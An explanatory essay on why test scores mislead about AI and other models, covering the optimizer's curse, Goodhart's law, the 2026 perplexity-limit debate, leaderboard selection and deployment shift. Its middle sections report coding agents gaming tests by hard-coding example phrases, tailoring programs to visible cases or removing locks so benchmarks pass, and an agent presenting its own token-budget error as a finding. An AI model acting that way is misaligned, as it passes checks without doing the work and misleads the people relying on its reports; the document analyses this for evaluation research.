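Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images. Their accuracy varied much more on *stress tests*, which used images altered by, for example, pixelation or a change in contrast, and nobody could have picked the better copies from their ordinary test scores. The same happened with models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

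Later work found that the ordinary score is still informative in many settings. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported that, across a wide range of image models, those with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on new kinds of data. They found this in tasks using everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera images. The link was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue samples from new hospitals. In 2022 Damien Teney and colleagues showed that the link can even reverse on real data, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data. They argued that earlier studies had missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

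These findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, and a large lead on the ordinary test is likely to persist when conditions change somewhat. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal test results, so those results could not be used to choose between them. A team that has narrowed its candidates to a few models with almost the same loss has the same problem, and needs stress tests based on the conditions it expects.

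### How far loss predicts the abilities of language models

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 0.5, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

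Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, in a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. *Pretraining loss* measures only the result of the first stage. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that this loss falls as a power law in the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power, which looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

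Performance on particular tasks is much less regular than loss. Researchers who pooled existing results in 2025 found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

Average loss can be a poor guide to performance on a task, partly because the task can depend on many tokens. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, the whole answer is right 12% of the time. That rises to 36% at 0.95 per token and 82% at 0.99. Between 0.90 and 0.99, the loss per token falls only from 0.11 to 0.01, which can be too small a change to notice in an average over ordinary text. A model may also lower its average loss without improving at the task, by learning facts and phrases the task doesn't require.

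### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 this technical question became political. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. His essay included OpenAI's own figures. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they describe perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

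In pretraining, a model has to pick up the patterns behind text to predict it well, and Pachocki regards progress on this as the main source of surprising new abilities. Measuring prediction therefore doesn't require anyone to guess which abilities will come next and write tests for them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. (These are average losses, since perplexity can't be lower than 1.) As the loss fell, models gained new skills, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, and wants companies to agree not to cross a limit until they can better understand and monitor their models.

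Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is to using it as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

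| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked it and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most.

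Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies normally try to make test scores look better, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to do the opposite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives a probability of zero to text that does occur. A subtler change would also work. If a model with an average loss of 0.80 gave the right token a probability of only two in a billion in 1% of cases, its loss in those cases would be 20 and its average would rise to 0.99, which on paper would cancel the whole improvement since GPT-3.5.

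The third objection concerns safety. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

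Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16, the loss per token is 2.77 when the word is one token but 1.39 when it is two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, although the prediction is no better. Companies can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would also have to use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily put together a shared data set.

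Pachocki had anticipated some of this. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and the essay listed the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of progress outside pretraining among the challenges. Kaplan wants companies to track not only loss but also the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They agree that loss is informative but incomplete, and differ mainly over how much weight a limit should place on it.

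OpenAI's record gives some support to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. A limit on loss would have done little to slow that progress. Since GPT-5.3 the loss has fallen sharply again, so a limit would restrict more now. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because OpenAI measured it on a small amount of held-out text. The capability scores in Kaplan's comparison come from benchmarks, which are also proxies, so a 22-point lead on the index need not mean an equally large lead in real work.

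If reinforcement learning can't keep producing large gains without better pretraining, a limit on loss would eventually also hold back the finished models. But Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They still think the limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would slow development for a time and companies could add other restrictions later.

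## Why the best-scoring strategy disappoints

A loss function can mislead by measuring the wrong thing, but even an unbiased test of the right thing leads to disappointment once somebody picks the highest scorer. Suppose a team tests 100 candidate strategies whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the strategy's true quality plus a random error, also with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so any one score is as likely to be too high as too low.

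The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average the winner's true quality is about 1.77, half its score, and the other half is luck.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and suggested that it may be one reason why decision-makers distrust formal analyses. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice is sound and only the estimate is too optimistic. In the example, 1.77 is much better than the 0 expected from a random pick, though less than the 2.51 that the truly best candidate is worth. Gelman sees a similar structure in the *winner's curse* at auctions, where the lowest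 bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the costs.

A longer search finds better strategies, but it inflates the score by just as much:

| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

More accurate tests reduce the disappointment. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, the winner among 100 candidates scores 2.80 and has a true value of 2.24. Disappointment also shrinks when the candidates' true values are further apart, because luck is then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of their original figures for this effect but left the pattern unchanged.

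### The release filter

Most organisations set a pass mark instead of releasing only the top scorer, which has a similar effect. Suppose the 100 candidates above need a score of at least 1. About 24% pass, with an average score of 1.83 but an average true value of 0.92. Those that fail score −0.58 on average but are worth −0.29, so the test underrated them, but nobody finds out because nobody deploys them. A test whose errors balance out across all candidates therefore looks too optimistic to anyone who judges it by the strategies that reach the market.

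The filter also affects tests that only pass or fail a strategy. Suppose 500 of 1,000 strategies would work in deployment, and a test judges 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones correctly. Deployment reveals the 50 bad strategies that passed (false acceptances) but not the 50 good ones that failed (false rejections), because those are never deployed. If only 100 of the 1,000 would work, the test passes 90 good strategies and 90 bad ones, so half of those released fail even though the test is right 90% of the time.

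Strategies that fail a test are usually not deployed, so people rarely find out which of them would have worked. This is a main reason why tests seem to under-predict failure so consistently. It also distorts how people fix their tests, because a team that tightens its test after every visible failure gets no similar evidence when the test becomes too strict. Where failure would do little harm, the team can deploy a few rejected strategies to see how they do.

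### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The winner in these examples was only lucky, but a search can also produce strategies that score well because of a flaw in the test. Krentsel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race, a bug in which two parts of a program interfere because they use the same data at the same time. If a race happens to go undetected in testing, the evaluator has simply missed a bug, but it is reward hacking if a coding agent removes the locks that prevent races because the program runs faster without them, and the test conditions never trigger a race.

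Repeating the test helps to tell luck from exploitation. A lucky gain tends to vanish in a fresh test of the same kind, but the key-value store that kept only seeds would have shown its sixfold gain every time its developers ran the benchmark.

Both effects are examples of *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants in 2018, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied them to chatbots trained on a reward model.

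*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. Scores contain noise, so the strategy with the highest score tends to be one that the noise helped. In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship breaks down outside the range in which people observed it. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training examples, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. *Causal* Goodhart arises when the measure is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the strategy manipulates the measurement. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do that but expected later ones to be capable of it.

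To measure how far optimisation can go before it does harm, Gao and colleagues needed more human ratings than they could afford. They used a large reward model in place of the human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised chatbots to score well with the small models and checked the results with the large one. The scores from the small models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

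One of their two methods was *best-of-n*, in which the chatbot drafts n replies and the small model picks one. Here the true reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chatbot's output has moved from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies (d ≈ 2.4), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (d ≈ 3.2). Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. When they trained with reinforcement learning instead, a penalty for leaving the original behaviour worked no better than stopping early.

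Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the expected quality is

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart.

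Rare but enormous errors can also make a longer search useless. Suppose a test measures quality exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a scoring fault that adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points. True quality has a standard deviation of 1, as before. The top scorer among 10 candidates has an average true quality of about 1.5, and the top scorer among 100 about 2.3. The average falls to 1.2 among 1,000 candidates and to roughly 0 among 10,000, the same as a random pick. With 10,000 candidates, several trigger the fault, and the one with the largest bonus wins whatever its quality. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. In general, when quality follows a bell curve and the errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, picking the top scorer from a very large pool is no better than picking at random.

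The amount of human feedback also limits how far developers can safely optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of replies. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost as well, which would still mean slow growth. Their theory implies that developers should let d² grow only in line with log M, because moving further risks fitting the reward model's errors.

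### Trading rules, leaderboards and coding agents

Investors *backtest* a trading rule by calculating what it would have earned on past prices. They often judge the rule by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns fluctuate. Over a single year, a worthless rule's annual Sharpe ratio varies by luck around 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. Someone who tests ten unrelated worthless rules can therefore expect the best to score about 1.5, which looks like skill. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that fairly few attempts are needed to find a high simulated return. It adds that analysts rarely report the number of attempts, so investors can't correct for it.

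*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, an online trading platform. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. Some of the weakness in this relationship is unavoidable, because the later record could be as short as six months, and luck dominates returns over so short a time. Better evidence of overfitting is that strategies fell further short of their backtests when their creators had run more backtests.

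AI companies can choose among versions of a model in the same way. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

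Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the copies' scores agreed within their margins of error. That is true, but picking the highest score inflates the result even when the scores differ only because of such errors. The two sides mainly disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two figures from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and a gain of about 50 from 20. Arena objects that these figures follow from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

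The identical copies allow a rough check. One copy's score had a margin of about ±21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of the error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. Arena is right that this inflation fades as new votes come in. If a company tested more than ten versions of a model at once, Arena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

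Versions of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them inflates the top score less than testing unrelated models would. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related versions inflate it as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how similar the versions are. They also examined 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed sets of questions, is better than the one ranked just below it. Even without any allowance for selection, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support.

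The leading coding agents are hard to tell apart by their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top two agents each solved 396 tasks, and that statistical tests could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. On a larger version of the benchmark, the tests separated 14 of 23 pairs.

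The widest gap in any of these studies comes from AI agents that build other agents. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written requirement, such as building an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two example cases. Each coding agent could submit its work up to ten times and see its score on the examples. The researchers then ran the finished program, unchanged, on six unseen cases. In 11 of 50 runs, the last score on the examples was at least 90 out of 100, but those 11 programs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

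One of them, which the model Qwen3.6 wrote for analysing databases, looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries prepared for each. It scored 96 on the examples. On five of the six unseen requests it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it found none of the phrases, and on the sixth it looked for a table that didn't exist.

Selection and cheating explain only part of the gap. The unseen cases were designed to cover parts of the written requirement that the examples left out, so a program could also fail because its builder had neglected those parts. Also, across all 50 runs, 58% of the recorded attempts at unseen cases produced no valid result, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time.

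A second experiment in the same study compares visible and unseen cases more fairly, because both came from the same pool. The coding agents tried to improve a working program. Over 25 runs, the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Luck contributed to the gap, because the researchers kept the version that did best on only 10 to 50 visible cases, and in 19 runs it led the next best by at most one solved case. In 14 runs, the coding agents also tailored their programs to the visible cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, wrote special instructions for the visible types of office task and had the program choose among them by keyword. That program gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

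Individual scores in the study are uncertain because most builders attempted each task only once. When GPT-5.6 Sol built the same program three times, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. In tests on two tasks, two examples were much better than none, but four were no better than two.

### Correcting for selection

The simplest correction is *shrinkage*, which moves each score towards the average by the formula given above. In the example with 100 candidates, the fraction is one half, so the winner's 3.55 becomes 1.77. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". A team that doesn't know the fraction can estimate it by testing every candidate twice and calculating the correlation between the two rounds.

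Shrinkage leaves the order unchanged if every score is equally reliable, but otherwise it can change the choice. Suppose candidates average 70 points and their true quality has a standard deviation of 10. Candidate A scores 90 in a short test whose error has a standard deviation of 15, and candidate B scores 85 in a long test whose error has a standard deviation of 2. After shrinkage toward the average, A's estimated quality is about 76 and B's is about 84, so B is the better choice. Shrinkage can't correct for reward hacking, because a strategy that exploits a flaw in the test gets a higher score every time.

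Retesting only the winner removes the luck without any formula, because its new score will average 1.77, its true quality. But if the team dislikes the result, revises the strategy and tries again, the retest becomes part of the search. Singh and colleagues therefore want Chatbot Arena to publish every result, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to about three versions at a time. Yang and Chen propose a correction for when the number of attempts is secret. They calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing, under different assumptions about how similar the versions were.

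Some benchmarks have held up well despite years of repeated use. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, using the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and gains on the old images were matched by gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder rather than to researchers overfitting the old ones. That year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and the organisers use another part for the final ranking. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

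Large test sets are part of the explanation. If 1,000 unrelated models all have a true accuracy of 75%, the best of them will score only about 0.6 percentage points too high on ImageNet's 50,000 original test images. On a 20-question test, the best of just ten such models will score about 15 points too high.

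## Test conditions unlike real use, and failures too rare to show

A large test set removes most of the luck from a score, but its cases may still differ from those that people meet in use. Suppose an AI system fails on 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. On a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are easy, its failure rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

In a workplace where half the tasks are hard, it is

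0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%

The system handles each kind of task equally well in both places, and only the mix has changed. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, calls this an *exposure effect* and argues that it is predictable. If loss means the failure rate on one type of task, then

deployment loss − benchmark loss = Σ (share in use − share in benchmark) × loss

where the sum runs over all types of task. Here the easy tasks contribute (0.5 − 0.9) × 2%, or −0.8 percentage points, and the hard ones contribute (0.5 − 0.1) × 40%, or 16 points. The total is 15.2 points, the whole difference between 5.8% and 21%.

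Gans writes that deployment loss exceeds benchmark loss exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst. This is true only if "most-used" means used more than in the benchmark. An office where 60% of the tasks are easy still has a failure rate of 17.2%, three times the benchmark's. If all the tasks were easy, the failure rate would be 2%, and the benchmark would overestimate it.

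A change in the mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second system fails on 8% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It fails more often than the first on the benchmark (8.7% against 5.8%) but less often in the workplace (11.5% against 21%). The second system is the better choice wherever more than about 19% of tasks are hard.

Gans therefore wants AI companies to publish results for each category of task, so that organisations can weight them to match their own work. Lee gives an example from the Epoch Capabilities Index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. A software company that looked only at the overall index would have chosen the model that scored lower on software engineering.

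Reweighting corrects only for the mix of tasks. If the workplace's hard tasks are also harder than the benchmark's, and the system fails on 50% of them instead of 40%, the overall failure rate rises by five more points to 26%, an increase that reweighting the benchmark's categories can't predict.

It may also be difficult to tell which tasks are hard for a model. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares such a system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it can answer correctly, and longer planks between them sag more. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.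 If the pylons stand at random points, the average span underfoot is twice the ordinary average.

Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span, but people would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Gans suggests that this is why models with much better benchmark scores still fail in surprising places. But the comparison assumes that a benchmark counts every span once. A benchmark that picked its tasks at random from real requests would land on long spans as often as users do, and would correctly give 6.8.

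### Medical models in new hospitals

In an *external validation*, researchers test a finished model on patients from a hospital that took no part in developing it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

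The best-known case is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many American hospitals use Epic's software for patient records, and the company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the AUROC there was only 0.63. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. About 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so only about one alert in eight was correct.

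A different proportion of sepsis patients cannot by itself explain the lower AUROC, because the measure compares one patient who has the condition with one who doesn't. The timing of the scores may explain part of it. A 2024 study by another Michigan team found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the team used scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time when it used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and these orders enter the patient's record. A model can score well by detecting the doctors' suspicion, which is no use as an early warning. This is a requirement gap, and it would remain even if the test patients were just like those at the new hospital.

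Epic overhauled the model in 2022, so the 2021 results describe the old version. The new version uses a more standard definition of sepsis, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had matched specialists on stored photographs, and Thai clinics hoped to use it to give patients a result within minutes instead of weeks. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed its use in 11 clinics and reported their findings in 2020. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses put through it as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken for the photographs, and slow internet connections delayed the uploads.

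The system could be just as accurate as before on the images it accepted and still help far fewer patients than the earlier tests had suggested. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy, and some would have lost a day's work to make the trip. A test on clear stored photographs could not measure these extra trips or the lost work.

The system did better in a later study, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022. The study covered more than 7,600 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who read the same images, and raised about as many false alarms as they did. It could therefore be useful outside the laboratory, and the early trouble in the clinics was a reason to change how staff used it.

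Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Vesela Kovacheva and colleagues took a model that had previously succeeded in predicting severe bleeding after childbirth and tested it on 87,662 deliveries. The AUROC was only 0.60. It rose to 0.75 after they refitted the model to local data, so the patients' records contained useful information that the original model had weighted badly for these hospitals. A small hospital may not have enough cases to refit the model.

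An average can also hide large differences between groups. Bellibatlu and colleagues evaluated a model on 99,492 records of diabetes patients from American hospitals and found that its AUROC differed by 0.26 between demographic groups. A hospital that mainly treats the group with the worst predictions should expect the model to perform below its average. The researchers also cite a widely used risk score that directed Black patients away from extra care because it predicted spending on health care instead of the need for it. People with poor access to care cost less even when they are just as ill. Testing the score on more representative patients would not have helped, because it would still have predicted spending.

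### Code and office work

The automatic tests in a programming benchmark also check only part of what people want from a code change. In open-source projects, *maintainers* decide whether to merge a proposed change into the shared code. A change may fix the reported bug and still be too long, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes that AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR concludes that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

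Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On average, acceptance by maintainers was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score after this correction and 35 points below without it.

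The maintainers and the automatic tests judged the same solutions to the same tasks, so a different mix of tasks cannot explain why their verdicts differed. Some solutions did not fix the original problem or broke other code, which means the tests had missed ordinary bugs. Others worked but were badly written, which suggests that the maintainers had requirements the tests did not check.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a change after a review. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change include its own tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

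An earlier METR study from 2025 used 18 much larger tasks. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR staff reviewed the code and found none of its solutions ready to merge. These figures are rough because they come from one model and 18 tasks, but they suggest that passing the tests is weaker evidence that code is ready to merge when the task is larger.

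Programming tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. In a small sample, METR found this problem in only 1 of 27 tasks. The designers of SWE-bench Verified had already tried to remove unfair tests, so the problem may be more common in other benchmarks.

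In October 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind the Capabilities Index, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%, the highest of the six.

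Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the difficult ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who relied on that report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however well it met the other requirements.

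The companies' next models took part in a second round in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on Epoch's own work, and even Fable 5.2 could not do this work without correction.

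Other employers might get different results, because the trial covers only a few kinds of work at one organisation. The trial may also understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will be harder than the organisation's real mix of work.

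The Remote Labor Index is stricter. It consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and a project counts as completed only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%.

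Part of the gap between 15.8% and the scores at Epoch comes from the all-or-nothing rule, because each requirement adds another chance to fail the whole project, just as each token adds another chance of error in a long answer. The share of projects completed is the better measure for a client who wants finished work, while the share of requirements met is more useful to an employee who will correct the draft anyway.

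### Failures too rare for the test

A test can use exactly the right mix of cases and still be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

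For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Ten thousand trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 3,300.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a 1-in-100,000 failure never appears |
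|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 trials. If people then use the system 100 million times, the failure will happen about 1,000 times. The developer may have run the test properly and reported the result honestly.

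The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the test leaves out 1% of real uses, such as requests in a language that nobody on the team speaks. The system might fail on all of them. After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about 1.03% instead of 0.03%. Another million trials of the same kind would hardly lower it, because they would leave out the same 1%.

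### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to get more information from a small test. A language model's output is partly random, so a request it almost always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. An ordinary test records only whether the model refused. Jones and colleagues measured the chance of a harmful answer, which they call the *elicitation probability*. They could often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear.

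Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred requests of the kind that people might make, and measure each one's elicitation probability.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p) and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a request is. A request that is the worst of 1,000, for example, has a rarity of 1 in 1,000.
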